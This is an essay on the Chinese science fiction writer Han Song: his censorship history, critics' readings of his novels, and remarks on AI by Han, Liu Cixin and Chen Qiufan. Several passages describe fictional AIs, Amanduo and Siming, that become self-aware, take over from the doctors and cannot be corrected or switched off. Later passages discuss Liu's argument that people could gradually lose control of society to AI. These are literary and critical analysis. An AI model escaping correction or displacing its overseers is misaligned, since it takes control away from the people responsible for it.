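# Han Song in China's debate on AI risk and the technological future

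## Han Song and the setting in which he writes

Han Song (韩松, born 1965) is a Chinese science fiction writer who has worked since 1991 for Xinhua, China's state news agency. He has won the Galaxy Award, the leading Chinese prize for science fiction, six times. His novels are dark and often grotesque, and most are about people whom China's modernisation has deformed. Newspapers quote him, and the technology company Tencent has hosted him as a speaker, so he is visible in the country's debate about technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). This visibility does not amount to influence in the sense of a traceable effect on what others argued, believed or decided.

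Han comes from Chongqing, in the south-west, and studied English and journalism at Wuhan University between 1984 and 1991, according to the entry *Han Song* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. The fullest list of his fiction is *A Bibliography of English Language Fiction for Han Song*, compiled up to March 2019 by Dark Moon Books, which published an English primer to his work. It begins in 1982 with "Panda Yuyu", a story in a Chongqing newspaper for the Young Pioneers, the Communist children's organisation. His main novels are *2066: Red Star Over America* (2000), *Red Ocean* (2004), a trilogy about trains (*Subway*, 2010 or 2011; *High-Speed Rail*, 2012; *Track*, 2013) and a trilogy about medicine (*Hospital*, 2016; *Exorcism*, 2017; *Dead Souls*, 2018). Michael Berry's English translations of the medical trilogy began to appear in 2023.

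### The New Wave

Han started out when Chinese science fiction was close to collapse. Zhan Ling (2014), in *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型*, a history of the genre in the early 1980s, describes a surge of new writing that ran into the campaign against "spiritual pollution", which the Communist Party began in 1983. By about 1985 the magazines were in trouble. Science and Technology Daily (2024) recalls that two of them had planned to award the first Galaxy prize together, but one closed before the ceremony. The other, later renamed *Science Fiction World*, printed several of Han's stories in 1987 and 1988.

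Literary critics took much longer to notice. Song Mingwei, a scholar at Wellesley College in the United States, remembers a conference where Han and a younger writer, Fei Dao, were the "awkward outsiders" among famous novelists such as Mo Yan and Yu Hua. In his talk, Fei Dao compared science fiction to a lonely hidden army. Song recalled the conference in The Wire China's *Mingwei Song on the New Wave of Chinese Science Fiction* (2021) and said both men's talks had won him over.

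Song uses "New Wave" for the darker, more experimental Chinese science fiction that began around 1989 and includes Han's work. In *After 1989*, Song (2015) presents it as both a subversion of the genre's older utopianism and a variation on it, so the hope of a perfected China remains even in stories that turn dark. Song (2021) identifies three utopian themes that these writers rework: China's rise, the myth of its high-speed development, and the use of technology to move beyond the human. Han's fiction about trains and hospitals closely fits the last two. Song's *再現「不可見」之物* (2016), an essay on how fiction represents the "invisible", uses Han as one of its two main examples and describes him as writing about the reality that mainstream literature leaves out. China Daily (2026) reported that by April 2026 Song was describing a second wave of younger authors, which puts Han among the founders.

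### A state journalist who writes dark fiction

Han is a senior editor at Xinhua, whose job is to report China's progress the way the state wants. Paper Republic, a website on Chinese literature in translation, describes him in its profile *Han Song 韩松* as a journalist who has "seen much and been allowed to say little". PEN America's profile, *Han Song*, contains nearly the same phrase, so the two are probably not independent sources.

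Han has described science fiction in both critical and official terms. In 2005 he wrote that it let him explore the deceit, the vice and the "new ignorance" of Chinese people in a technological civilisation; the French scholar and translator Loïc Aloisio quotes the passage in his study *Han Song*. In May 2024, as chairman of the Xingyun (Nebula) Awards for Chinese science fiction, Han told the audience that the genre had always kept step with national rejuvenation and modernisation, and that the reform era had released its creative power, Science and Technology Daily reported. A chairman's speech at an awards ceremony is weak evidence of his private views, but it may have been sincere, since his novels are about modernisation.

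The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that Han's position at a state-owned magazine protects him and lets him shrug off the disappearance of his books from the shops. One episode counts against this interpretation. In the late 2010s somebody emptied Han's official account on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, and for several weeks neither he nor his readers could open it. Aloisio attributes this to the authorities.

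### The publication record

In 2012 the Los Angeles Times reported, in *Chinese science fiction's subversive politics*, that most of Han's novels were banned. Later profiles have repeated the claim, but his publication record does not support it. Dark Moon Books lists five novels up to 2011, two of them minor early works, all from mainland Chinese publishers. Mainland publishers released five more by 2018. The newspaper also mentioned that a revised edition of *Red Star Over America* had come out that January. The only banned text it named, "My Homeland Does Not Dream", is a short story.

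There is good evidence that this story was blocked. It imagines a state that drugs its citizens so that they work and shop in their sleep, and it touches on the persecution of the Falun Gong religious movement and on the Cultural Revolution. Han told Aloisio (2016), in *Ma Patrie ne rêve pas*, that it could never appear openly because it satirised the country: "It's political." According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a Chinese magazine printed the story in 2007 and it was quickly banned. Aloisio found it only as a text that readers passed around online, and the earliest printing that Dark Moon Books lists is an English translation from 2020. Han's statement makes the online-only account more likely, though he and Aloisio could both have missed a printing that was quickly withdrawn.

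Aloisio and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction both date Han's first notable story, "Gravestone of the Universe", to 1991, and Dark Moon Books places it in the first issue of the Taiwanese magazine *Huanxiang*, which came out that year. Comma Press' *Han Song* wrongly dates its appearance in *Huanxiang* to 1981 and adds that the story waited ten years for publication on the mainland. The magazine did not exist in 1981, and Han was at most sixteen. Perhaps someone who knew of a ten-year delay took 1991 for the end of it and counted backwards.

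The delay was shorter than it first appears. Xinhua's own book imprint published a collection that included the story and shared its title in Beijing in 1998, seven years after the Taiwanese printing. Dark Moon Books also lists a reprint in *Science Fiction World* in September 1992, which would shorten the delay to about a year, but no other catalogue confirms it.

The usual explanation for the rejection is that the story was too dark, but Han thought publishers had turned it down on commercial grounds, as too obscure for their readers. Aloisio (2016), in *Les Pierres tombales cosmiques*, points out that most Chinese publishers of science fiction specialised in children's books. Han's account deserves some credence because he was willing to call the other refusal political.

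Mainland publishers sometimes printed texts on sensitive subjects. They issued the story "Dark Room" three times, although Aloisio (2023), in *La science-fiction comme allégorie du massacre de la place Tian'anmen*, reads it as an allegory of the killings of 1989.

| Text | Known publication |
|---|---|
| "Gravestone of the Universe" | Taiwan, 1991; mainland magazine, 1992 (one source only); Beijing collection, 1998 |
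| *2066: Red Star Over America* | Heilongjiang, 2000; Shanghai, revised, 2012; Jiangsu, 2018 |
| *Red Ocean* | Shanghai, 2004 |
| "My Homeland Does Not Dream" | Online in Chinese; English translation in print, 2020; a 2007 Chinese magazine printing is doubtful |
| "Dark Room" | Mainland magazine, 2009; collections, 2016 and 2018 |
| *Subway* | Shanghai, 2010 or 2011 |
| *High-Speed Rail* | New Star Press, 2012 |
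| *Track* | Shanghai, 2013 |
| *Hospital*, *Exorcism*, *Dead Souls* | Shanghai, 2016, 2017 and 2018 |

Sources differ slightly on the date of *Subway*. Dark Moon Books gives 2011, while Aloisio cites pages from a 2010 edition. A list of titles also leaves larger gaps, because it cannot show whether editors cut passages before printing, how many manuscripts Han never submitted, or which books shops later removed. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports that many of his works soon disappear from shops, but it gives no removal order or date for any particular novel. The Los Angeles Times may have been referring to withdrawal after publication. On present evidence, one story almost certainly never got past the censors, another reached the mainland late for disputed reasons, and all the known novels were published.

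### Technological alienation and other dangers

Chinese critics call what happens to Han's characters technological alienation (科技异化 or 技术异化). The term means that technology people made comes to control them and cuts them off from one another and from themselves.

The idea goes back to Karl Marx. In manuscripts of 1844, Marx argued that wage labour estranges workers in several ways. The thing they make belongs to someone else and confronts them as a foreign power. The work is not their own either, since they do it only because they must. They lose the free, creative activity that Marx thought distinctive of human beings, and they become strangers to other people. Marx blamed this on who owns the work and its product, not on the machine. Writers on *technological* alienation often shift some of the blame to the machine, which is a real change to the theory.

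The word "alienation" also has a political history in China. In the early 1980s, theorists such as Wang Ruoshui argued that alienation could arise under socialism too. Deng Xiaoping attacked that argument in October 1983, as the campaign against spiritual pollution began.

In *Reality has become increasingly science fiction-like*, a speech he gave at a Tencent event in January 2022, Han called mobile phones "a new organ of the human body", as hard to part with as the liver. When a family sits at dinner with everyone looking at a screen, every phone works exactly as its makers and owner want, but nobody planned for the family to stop talking, and nobody can quite put the phone down.

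A person can be alienated by a machine that works exactly as intended. This makes alienation different from loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct, correct or stop. It also differs from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a working system for a harmful end such as fraud, and from job loss, where an employer gives a machine the work that somebody used to do for pay. These dangers can overlap, and a clerk who keeps her job but spends the day following instructions from software may be more alienated than a colleague who has left. But the remedies differ. More reliable AI would reduce the risk of losing control of it, policing would deter some misuse, and retraining might help people whose jobs have gone, but none of these would get the family talking.

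In "My Homeland Does Not Dream", the drug does what the state wants. The hero finds excellent work finished in his name, cannot remember doing it, and feels that he is taking the fruit of someone else's labour. At night his wife looks at him without recognition. He is more alienated than Marx's worker, who knew that he had been working. The story also makes fun of Han himself, since in it the national news agency runs a long report praising the drug's manufacturer.

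Han describes more than one danger. Near the end of the Tencent speech, he said that technology was becoming an independent form of life, "breaking free from human manipulation", which describes a loss of human control. Anyone tracing his influence therefore has to ask which of the two ideas a later speaker picked up. An official warning about AI escaping its operators would not by itself show that Han's older theme had influenced officials.

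### Two other writers, and where the argument happens

Liu Cixin wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, which *Science Fiction World* first serialised in 2006 (Lu, Yin and Xu, *中国科幻的下一章*, 2026). In 2015 he became the first Chinese writer to win a Hugo Award, the best-known international prize in science fiction, according to Wired (2021).

Chen Qiufan worked in marketing for the internet company Baidu and then for a virtual-reality start-up, and has written full-time since 2017. In September 2026 he won his seventh Galaxy Award, for the novel *Ocean Break*, according to Li (2026), *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer*, in the state-run Global Times.

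All three men now write in a country that treats science fiction as an industry. Wired put the industry's value at 66 billion yuan in 2021. People's Daily's *China's sci-fi industry gains new momentum* (2026) gives a research institute's figure of 126.1 billion yuan for 2025, up 15.7 per cent in a year. The money brings novelists invitations to speak to engineers and officials, at company events and at conventions and festivals supported by local governments. Han began his Tencent speech by remarking that people often think of science fiction as a toy for putting children to sleep, and that an audience like his had been unheard of. Such events also favour speakers who can make the future sound like an opportunity.

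State media have the widest reach. When Liu spoke at Chengdu Science Fiction Week in November 2026, Xinhua's *From imagined worlds to immersive experiences, AI reshapes China's sci-fi landscape* (2026) quoted his question about what kind of future people would move towards together. The report was mostly about how AI cuts the cost of visual effects. Such a quotation is good evidence that editors found the question acceptable, but we can learn very little from it about whether anyone in government took the question up.

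Scholars debate what the fiction means in academic journals, though some of their work is about the publishing trade. Lü and Fang (2025), in *1991—2006 年《科幻世界》科幻文学生产机制发展流变研究*, study how *Science Fiction World* trained its authors and learned to sell books. Song's 2016 essay and Zhan's history came out in a Hong Kong journal. Texts can circulate on social media without an editor's approval, as "My Homeland Does Not Dream" did, but only as long as the page stays up.

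## The novels of 2000 to 2018 and how critics have read them

### *Red Star Over America*: a network that thinks for everyone

In *2066: Red Star Over America*, China is at the height of its power and has handed daily life over to Amanduo (阿曼多), a conscious computer network that manages money, energy, materials and information for the ten billion people on Earth. In *重訪「新中國」未來*, an essay on how recent novelists imagine China's future, Song Mingwei (2021) explains that the network also manages what people perceive and feel, so that they live in a pleasant dream. In *回到魯迅*, a study of illness in novels by Han and Sheng Keyi, Lai Peixuan (2021) adds that Amanduo filters information to make society look harmonious and plans every citizen's future. This is a comfortable form of technological alienation, in which the network does its job well and people have no worries, but they have nothing to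 decide and no longer think for themselves.

Then Amanduo develops a will to live, its mind splits and the network collapses. The Chinese government hurriedly switches on a backup system "with Chinese characteristics". At the time, the hero, a prodigy at the board game Go, is in the United States, sent by China to display the superiority of its culture. He has to face the world without the network that had managed his life.

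The Americans, who had refused to hand themselves over to Amanduo because they wanted to stay free, are no better off. Their country has sunk into economic decline and a second civil war, and in the end Martians defeat both countries. Han therefore offers little comfort to people who trust the machine or to people who reject it. The collapse is an unusual loss of control, because Amanduo goes mad but never attacks anyone, and the harm comes from how much people had left to it.

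### *Subway*: a train that cannot stop

*Subway* consists of five linked stories. Huang Hsuan-chang's study of the novel's ghosts and monsters, *「幻境」與「科幻境」* (2025), traces four of the stories to versions that Han published between 1997 and 2005. Han wrote the fifth for the book.

In the first, an ageing clerk called Old Wang, who spends his nights filling in forms, takes the last train home. The other passengers seem to be asleep. He reaches out to wake one, and his hand passes through the man's body. Later he sees small, faceless figures carry the sleepers off and put them into glass bottles full of green liquid. Nobody believes him, and one day he ends up in a bottle too.

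The train in the second story runs on with no station in sight. Time speeds up on board, and the passengers grow old during the journey. One of them, Zhou Xing, begins to suspect that the stations on all his earlier journeys were illusions, set up in advance by something like a supercomputer. Another, a climber called Xiaoji, makes his way along the train to find out what has happened in the other carriages. The people in each have evolved separately, and he cannot read their writing. He is still thrilled, and reports that the train is rushing towards newborn stars. By the time the train arrives at a platform several light years away, the passengers' descendants have taken the form of ants, fish, trees and grass. According to Song's 2016 essay, even this platform is an illusion.

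By the third story, about fifty years have passed, and people in the tunnels are turning into winged creatures with barcodes on their bodies. The explorers learn that the disaster was part of an experiment. The government appears to be running it, but the real operator is a company with business on several planets. In the fourth story, rats have taken over what is left of the human world. In the last, a boy and a girl come from an asteroid and try, without success, to find out why civilisation on Earth ended.

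A critic could blame the events of the plot on the train, the government, the company or the passengers who were so eager to get on, but some of the horrors may have little to do with trains. Huang compares the 1997 text of the first story with the 2011 text and finds that Han added the graveyard imagery later. In the early version the train pulls in smoothly and people board as usual, while in the later one the platform resembles a huge tomb and the waiting passengers look like gravestones. Between the two versions, Han had investigated a ghost legend in Yunnan, in the south-west, and read deeply in old Chinese ghost stories. Some of what looks like a comment on technology may come from that reading.

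### The *Hospital* trilogy: patients for life

Yang Wei, whose name sounds like the Chinese word for "impotence", drinks a bottle of mineral water, gets a stomach ache and ends up in a hospital in City C. The country has entered the "Age of Medicine". According to Lai, its official doctrine is that everyone is ill, and that illness cannot be cured but must be treated anyway. Even having no illness counts as an illness. Patients leave only to go to another hospital or the mortuary.

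The hospital also plans to treat the national character, a joke at the expense of Lu Xun (1881–1936), the founding figure of modern Chinese fiction. Lu Xun gave up medical studies because he thought healthy bodies were of little use to people with sick minds, which he hoped literature could change. In *Hospital*, doctors take the task back from writers. The state holds genetic data on the whole population and edits out defects, among them a "hunger gene" that supposedly explains the cannibalism, wars and riots of the past. It then draws up a standard model of citizens' behavior. Genes for patriotism and loyalty may follow. A professor who is also a model patient declares that this is the true way to save the country by medicine, and that Lu Xun's cure failed completely.

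The second volume, *Exorcism*, takes place on a hospital ship full of old men. One of its doctors, Professor Wangu, is also a novelist and treats patients by putting invented experiences and memories into their minds. He defines illness as a subjective feeling, so a patient who believes in a painless life counts as cured.

In *Dead Souls*, the third volume, the hospital has moved to Mars and revives the dead to treat them. The survivors end up on a spaceship where nobody dies naturally and a machine sets the date of each death. They can rebel only by dying at a time they choose.

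This goes further than the alienation in *Subway*. Old Wang at least wanted to go home, but the patients on the ship have memories that someone else wrote, so they may no longer know what they want.

### What the AI does in *Exorcism*

An AI called Siming (司命) runs the hospital ship. It shares its name with an old Chinese god who decided how long people lived. David Der-wei Wang's essay on Lu Xun and Han, *「懸想」與「神思」* (2020), describes how the AI goes astray and drives the doctors out of the wards. They set up a "shadow hospital", and the two sides confront each other. The patients have become part of the AI's calculations. The AI can even invent literature, and so control what the patients imagine.

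Song writes that Siming has become self-aware, as Amanduo did, and has begun to live for itself. It now practises medicine as a kind of performance art, and everybody has become a permanent patient. The old men watch the AI doctor's television programmes and join in writing literature, since this is now the most advanced therapy.

Lai gives the most detailed account of Siming's end. Siming's makers adapted it to local conditions by adding a routine for "red envelopes", the cash that Chinese patients slip to their doctors. It wants to be a poet, and it cannot understand why the people on board keep killing one another for power. When it simulates the future, it finds that the universe is ill, has turned itself into a hospital in the hope of a cure, and has concluded that human beings make the illness worse. The universe is going to destroy them and start again. Siming despairs and kills itself,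 but the people on the ship keep fighting and don't notice.

Wang writes that the hospital judges humanity incurable and decides to eliminate it, while Lai writes that the universe makes that decision. They may well mean the same event, since in the novel the universe has become a hospital.

*Exorcism* is therefore about loss of control as well as alienation. The doctors cannot correct the AI, Siming, or switch it off, and it has taken their place. But Siming differs from the AI that people usually warn about, which pursues a goal and removes anyone in its way. Siming finally kills itself, in large part because of human cruelty.

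The story is also hard to use as a forecast because Siming may never have existed, even within the novel. In *Exorcism*, Yang Wei learns that his earlier stay in hospital was a virtual treatment. In *Dead Souls*, he learns that he died long ago and that his stored consciousness made up the events of both earlier volumes from true and false memories.

### Technology, the West or the state

Of Han's critics, Ren Yijiang (2022) focuses most on technological alienation. Ren's article on *Subway*, *论《地铁》中的“新空间”想象与“启蒙话语”建构*, appeared in a mainland journal of popular-science writing and compares how young and old passengers see the train. The young take it as proof of progress and are proud of their country. The old rightly fear it, because the train ages people and then disposes of them. Ren finds that people lose their sense of who they are once a machine or a younger worker takes their place,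 and that the generations can no longer talk to each other.

Ren takes the cause from an article on Han that Zhan Ling published in 2019 in *中国文学批评*, a mainland journal of criticism. Zhan argued that technology had developed faster than the nation's culture and psychology, which should have supported it. Zhan thus blames the speed of change rather than technology itself. A modernising government could accept this explanation, since the remedy is for culture to catch up.

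Ren also connects the novel with Lu Xun, who attacked the crowds that stood and watched other people suffer. Ren argues that the young passengers have stopped looking at people at all, because they are looking at the technology.

Ren also links the hurry to the West, arguing that the repeated impact of Western civilisation left China afraid of falling behind for a century, and that this fear drove several generations to rush ahead with technology. Ren judges the Western model of modernisation only at the end, and cautiously, saying that the novel's gloom "seems" to suggest that the model, if nothing changes, is no way out for civilisation. Ren gives little support for this judgement. Western pressure may explain why China hurried, but it does not show that the model fails. Ren adds that the characters are unhappy and that speed and efficiency are worthless if they make people unhappy, but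 neither point is specifically about the West.

Huang has better evidence from the third story, where Han writes that human beings began changing into other creatures in the West and that the change then spread to the East. Huang takes this as a main theme of the book and reads the transformed bodies as resistance to capitalism and Western ideology. Huang also warns against treating China and the West as simple opposites, because in *Subway* they can no longer be separated.

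Song's essays also contain some evidence that the trouble on the train comes partly from China itself. In his 2016 essay, he notes that Beijing's subway began as a military shelter for a nuclear war. In his 2021 essay, he connects the strange events underground with an episode of mass sleepwalking in Beijing many years earlier, which he reads as a reference to the frenzy of the Red Guards, Mao's young followers in the Cultural Revolution.

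Critics have mostly read the *Hospital* trilogy as being about Chinese politics. Lai reads the hospital as the state, the doctors as the Communist Party and the patients as the people, and concludes that the sickness comes from those who claim to cure it. The details support this reading well, since so many official phrases would be unnecessary in a general complaint about technology. All patients on the ship have to study a handbook called *Principles of Hospital Engineering*, and each new ruler has it revised to include his own thought. The newspaper *Medicine News* boasts that the old nation has stopped stooping and stood up. Doctors must "tell the hospital's story well", a close echo of Xi Jinping's 2013 instruction to "tell China's story well".

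Lai also reads the trilogy as a critique of human nature, since people everywhere fight for power and try to live for ever. Lai thinks this wider subject made the satire vague enough for mainland publication.

Wang traces Han's hospital to an older political source, the campaign to correct people's thinking that Mao Zedong began in 1942 at the Communists' wartime base in Yan'an. Its slogan was "cure the illness to save the patient". Anybody might turn out to be ill, so the whole base became a kind of hospital. Han's hospital also produces the illnesses it treats.

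Wang also quotes a mainland reviewer, Li Zhiliang, who wrote in the book newspaper *中華讀書報* in 2018 that all three volumes can be summed up as "anti-scientism". Scientism is the belief that the methods of science can settle every question, including how to live. Chinese intellectuals debated it in 1923, and the believers won. As Wang notes, the Communist Party has long presented Marxism as the most scientific of doctrines, so an attack on scientism can also be an attack on the Party. This brings Li's reading close to Lai's, which is more openly political.

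Song's view helps to connect these readings. In the 2016 essay he writes that Liu Cixin is interested in technology itself, while Han is interested in it as a means of power. By 2021 Song went further, arguing that Amanduo, the subway and the hospital all end up running for their own sake, whether or not any human beings are left to serve. If Song is right, the machine and the state have merged in Han's novels, and the question of which one Han blames has no clear answer.

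### Does the place of publication decide the reading?

The wider group of studies does not fit the explanation that mainland critics write about technology because they cannot write about politics, while critics elsewhere say what Han really means. The comparison between Ren and Lai does fit it.

| Study | Published in | Main works | What does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren | Mainland China | *Subway* | Technology that outruns culture; perhaps the Western model |
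| Huang | Taiwan | *Subway* | Western modernity and capitalism, mixed with Chinese conditions |
| Song (2016) | Hong Kong | *Subway* and short stories | Technology as a means of power |
| Song (2021) | Hong Kong | *Red Star Over America*, *Hospital* trilogy | A system that runs for its own sake |
| Wang | Taiwan | *Hospital* trilogy | Political control and scientism |
| Lai | Taiwan | *Hospital* trilogy | The state, and then human nature |

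Huang's reading, published in Taipei, is closer to Ren's than to Lai's. Critics on both sides of the Taiwan Strait also use the idea of alienation. Lai approvingly quotes a master's thesis from Hangzhou in which Kong Weijia praises Han for showing how people live in an age of technological alienation.

Political readings have also appeared on the mainland. In 2015 the journal *中國比較文學* printed a Chinese translation of an article by Song, who credited the new science fiction with sharp social criticism and with showing "the technology of power". Another reading comes from Jia Liyuan, the critic who writes fiction as Fei Dao and spoke beside Han at the conference of literary novelists. He coined the phrase "Gloomy China" (鬼魅中國) for the country in Han's fiction, where ordinary life turns monstrous. Huang sees veiled political protest in this style. Jia's English article on the subject came out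 in an American journal in 2013, but a year later a Shanghai publisher printed his introduction to a collection of Han's stories, with the same phrase in its title.

The choice of novel seems to matter at least as much as the place. *Subway* is about a foreign invention that China adopted very quickly, so a critic naturally thinks of modernisation and the West. The trilogy is full of Party language, so a critic who discusses it at length can hardly avoid politics.

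That may be why mainland scholars have written so little about the trilogy. In 2021 Lai reported that few academic articles on it had appeared in mainland China, and that event reports and online reviews avoided its sharpest political irony. Lai suggests that political sensitivity was the reason but gives no examples of the avoidance. In 2019 Wang published a four-page article on Lu Xun and Han in a mainland journal. According to Lai, it was mostly about Lu Xun, with little on Han. The Taiwan version, published a year later, ran to 31 pages and discussed the trilogy in detail, including Mao's campaign. The difference fits Lai's claim, although a four-page limit, if the journal set one, would have forced Wang to leave most of this out anyway. Where critics publish probably affects how openly they can write about *Hospital* more than what they think Han's fiction is about.

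### The trilogy during the pandemic

Han finished the trilogy in 2018, and by early 2020 hospitals were at the centre of Chinese life. Wang, whose essay appeared in September 2020, linked the novels to the epidemic without presenting Han as a prophet. In a footnote to his discussion of "telling the hospital's story well", he notes that in February 2020, at the height of the epidemic, Xi called on the country to tell the story of its fight against the virus well. Han had written in *Exorcism* that the hospital would survive as long as its audience believed the story.

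The parallel is about propaganda, and Wang does not claim that Han foresaw the virus. Song and Lai both published on the trilogy in 2021 without discussing the pandemic. In these studies, at least, the pandemic added one more official slogan to a reading that critics had already developed.

### Han in studies of AI and fiction

Scholars of Chinese literature usually write about Han's AI to discuss something else. Song uses Amanduo and Siming to describe a state whose "super-consciousness" overrides the will of everyone in it. Wang uses the AI on the hospital ship to ask what literature is for. Lai comes closest to discussing AI itself, asking what life would mean if a medical AI replaced doctors and set the date of every patient's death, but soon returns to Lu Xun and the nation.

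Song's example of AI changing a person from within is Chen Qiufan's novel *Waste Tide* (2013). Its heroine, Xiaomi, is a migrant worker who sorts electronic waste. An experimental AI infects her, and her mind divides into "Xiaomi 0" and "Xiaomi 1", which fight for control. Her story is much easier to discuss as one about AI than Siming's suicide is, because the reader knows what the technology is, how it got into her and what it does.

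Other scholars have made similar choices. A thesis at the University of Edinburgh uses Han for its chapter on monsters and the novelist Hao Jingfang for its chapter on AI. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, held a seminar on stories about AI without Han on the panel. Two cases are too few to show that the field ignores Han, and a writer may miss a panel because he is busy. The thesis is stronger evidence, since its author knew Han's work well enough to give it a chapter and still chose another writer for the one on AI.

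## What Han Song, Liu Cixin and Chen Qiufan have said about AI, 2022 to 2026

### Han at Tencent

Han's longest known statement on technology in these years is a speech he gave in January 2022 at Tencent's Technology Innovation Week for Good. The event's name explains why he kept returning to what "benevolence" requires. He mentioned artificial intelligence only once, in a list of inventions that science fiction had predicted. ChatGPT was released ten months later, and the fashionable subject at the time of the speech was the metaverse, a shared virtual world.

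Han started from the claim that reality was turning into science fiction. He cited robots that swept floors and greeted hotel guests, and children at home who could watch astronauts teach physics. He also mentioned a flood that killed many people in a city's subway, a marathon where runners froze to death, and the masks and constant tests of the pandemic. He quoted a line from *Hospital* about the whole world becoming a hospital and said this seemed to be coming true. His examples show that life in China had become strange, but only some of them have much to do with technology, and people can foresee a subway flood without science fiction.

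He then argued that people should learn to think like science fiction writers, by inventing new concepts, wonders and worlds. He suggested a laboratory for ideas alongside the usual one for technology. He also listed five features of the new age that should make people cautious.

| Feature | Han's example | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | People once expected to travel freely round the solar system by the early 21st century | Be careful with loudly advertised dreams; sometimes do nothing, or go slowly |
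| Uncertainty | In *Jurassic Park*, a small fault can bring down the whole system | Take nothing for granted |
| Incompleteness | In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a supercomputer answers the ultimate question with "42" | Build trust instead of trying to control everything |
| Fragility | Hackers easily get into the control systems of smart cars | Stay humble and alert |
| Transience | Technologies, companies and celebrities' images do not last | Sometimes deal with the after-effects before making anything new |

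Han's advice to go slowly was about hype, though it could easily be mistaken for a warning about dangerous machines. He gave it while talking about delay, and his point was that promised inventions arrive late while people still need basic necessities. He did not repeat the advice at the end of the speech, when he discussed technology that escapes human control.

In that last part Han said he suspected that "the future" had become a living thing that no longer kept to human schedules, and he gave the pandemic as his example. He said technology was "similarly" coming to life and learning to evolve by itself, and that humanity's survival would depend largely on "mutual benevolence" between technology and the future.

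The future cannot literally be alive, so the first of these statements must be a metaphor. Han may have meant the one about technology literally, but he gave no separate reason for it, and the pandemic is not an example of people losing control of a machine. The hacked cars are better evidence, but the hacker still controls them, so they are a case of misuse. Han claimed that people were losing control of technology but hardly argued for it. He named no system that people had tried and failed to stop, and he proposed no way of keeping one under control.

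Chen has used almost the same image. In an undated podcast from the Centre for Science Futures, the think tank of the International Science Council, he compared science and technology to a species that has its own purpose and lives with people as a virus lives with its host. People in China who describe technology as a life form may therefore not have got the idea from Han.

### Sinotopia

Han wrote more directly about politics in *站在新起點上的「中托邦」* (roughly, "Sinotopia at a new starting point"), an essay that the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* published in December 2022. He probably wrote it before the Tencent speech, because in the essay Chengdu is still bidding to host the World Science Fiction Convention, and in the speech it has just won.

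The word Sinotopia (中托邦) came from Mark Harrison, a China scholar at the University of Tasmania, who had dinner with Han and other science fiction people in Beijing in January 2011. Harrison told them that anyone who wanted to study China's futures, in the plural, had to study its science fiction. He said there were utopias and dystopias, and now there should be a "sino-topia". Han advised him to study the psychology of China's leaders as well, and asked who he thought was shaping the country's future. Harrison said the simplest answer was the Communist Party.

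Ten years later, Han wrote, China seemed to have become a Sinotopia. He listed its Mars probe, its home-built aircraft carrier and the end of absolute poverty, but also power cuts, a gas explosion, the debts of the property company Evergrande and a villager who killed two people over a land dispute. A Sinotopia is therefore China as an imagined future that includes both the good and the bad.

Han called the rise of science fiction a great achievement of the Party. Without Deng Xiaoping's reforms, he wrote, there would be no *Three-Body Problem* and no Han Song. Officials now came to nearly every big event. Beijing's Party secretary and mayor attended the 2021 China Science Fiction Convention, and Gansu province sent a vice-governor to a festival in Dunhuang. Han attributed their interest to the Party's sense of mission and its attachment to technology and the future, which he saw in the 2021–2025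 five-year plan. The praise may be ironic, given what surrounds it in the essay, but Han also remembered going hungry as a child and may well have meant it.

The essay barely touches on AI, but it does show that Han thought the state had power over writers, rather than the other way around. He describes science fiction as growing under the Party's leadership and gives no example of a novelist changing an official's mind.

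### Writing with DeepSeek

Han's best-documented remark about a particular AI system concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. In May 2025 Vivian Wang reported in The New York Times that he had begun using it to help him write stories after doctors diagnosed him with dementia. Han told her that he had felt dispirited at first because the chatbot sometimes wrote a better story than he did. By the time of the interview he regarded it as merely a tool.

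Calling a chatbot a tool is very different from calling technology an independent life form, as Han did in the Tencent speech. The two views can be compatible, since a chatbot may be useful to one experienced writer while technology as a whole develops in ways nobody directs. But Han did not connect them in the remarks Wang reported, and a newspaper reader would have learned more about how a writer copes than about the dangers of AI.

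### Whether machines will replace writers

Liu started discussing AI earlier and has said far more about it. In June 2023 he said on a livestream that ChatGPT had helped him write speeches for that year's China Science Fiction Convention. He was running out of time, according to Qu's *Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, author of The Three-Body Problem, uses ChatGPT*. He thought the speeches were good. TechNode's *Renowned science fiction writer Liu Cixin admits use of ChatGPT for speechwriting* (2023) reports that he also expected AI to replace people in many jobs but not to rule over humanity any time soon.

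He has since become less comfortable about his own profession. China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025) reported that he said at a forum in December 2024 that he did not intend to use AI in his fiction but thought it might write well in five to ten years. Three months later, he said it could in theory replace science fiction writers in ten or twenty years, according to Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025). He explained that he used to agree that systems such as DeepSeek only recombined data and lacked feeling and experience, but now thought the gap between human and machine thinking was smaller than people supposed, and that writers should "stop comforting ourselves".

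Chen is calmer about AI. In November 2026, at a symposium in Russia, he told the Russian state agency Sputnik that AI might become a great science fiction writer one day, but not within ten years. He explained that it had no intentions of its own and could not start anything without an instruction. Two months earlier, he had complained to Li in Global Times that AI's prose was "too smooth, like glass that leaves no fingerprints". Chen has written with AI since 2017, and he gives it parts to play in long conversations, such as a philosopher or a scientist.

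Han, Liu and Chen were talking mainly about novelists. Of the three, Liu has gone furthest in discussing other work that AI might take.

### Liu's road of no return

On 28 March 2026 Liu joined a panel at the China Science Fiction Convention with Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, the technology investor Mi Lei and the astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan. The edited text is Mi, Liu and colleagues (2026), *现实的引力与想象的边界*. Mi asked whether people who hand their thinking over to AI are evolving or degenerating.

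Liu replied that people would first give AI repetitive and unimportant work, then more important decisions, until it ran most of society. He called this a road of no return (不归路). If people asked for their power back, the AI might even return it, but by then they might not want it and would not know how to use it. Humans would have lost control of the world, and asking whether this was evolution would no longer mean much.

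This is a much better argument about loss of control than Han's at Tencent, because Liu explains how people could lose control without any rebellion, simply by getting out of practice. Han had told a similar story in *Red Star Over America*, and Liu admires Han's work, once calling his own science fiction two-dimensional and Han's three-dimensional. But Liu did not mention Han on the panel, and he could easily have reached the idea without him.

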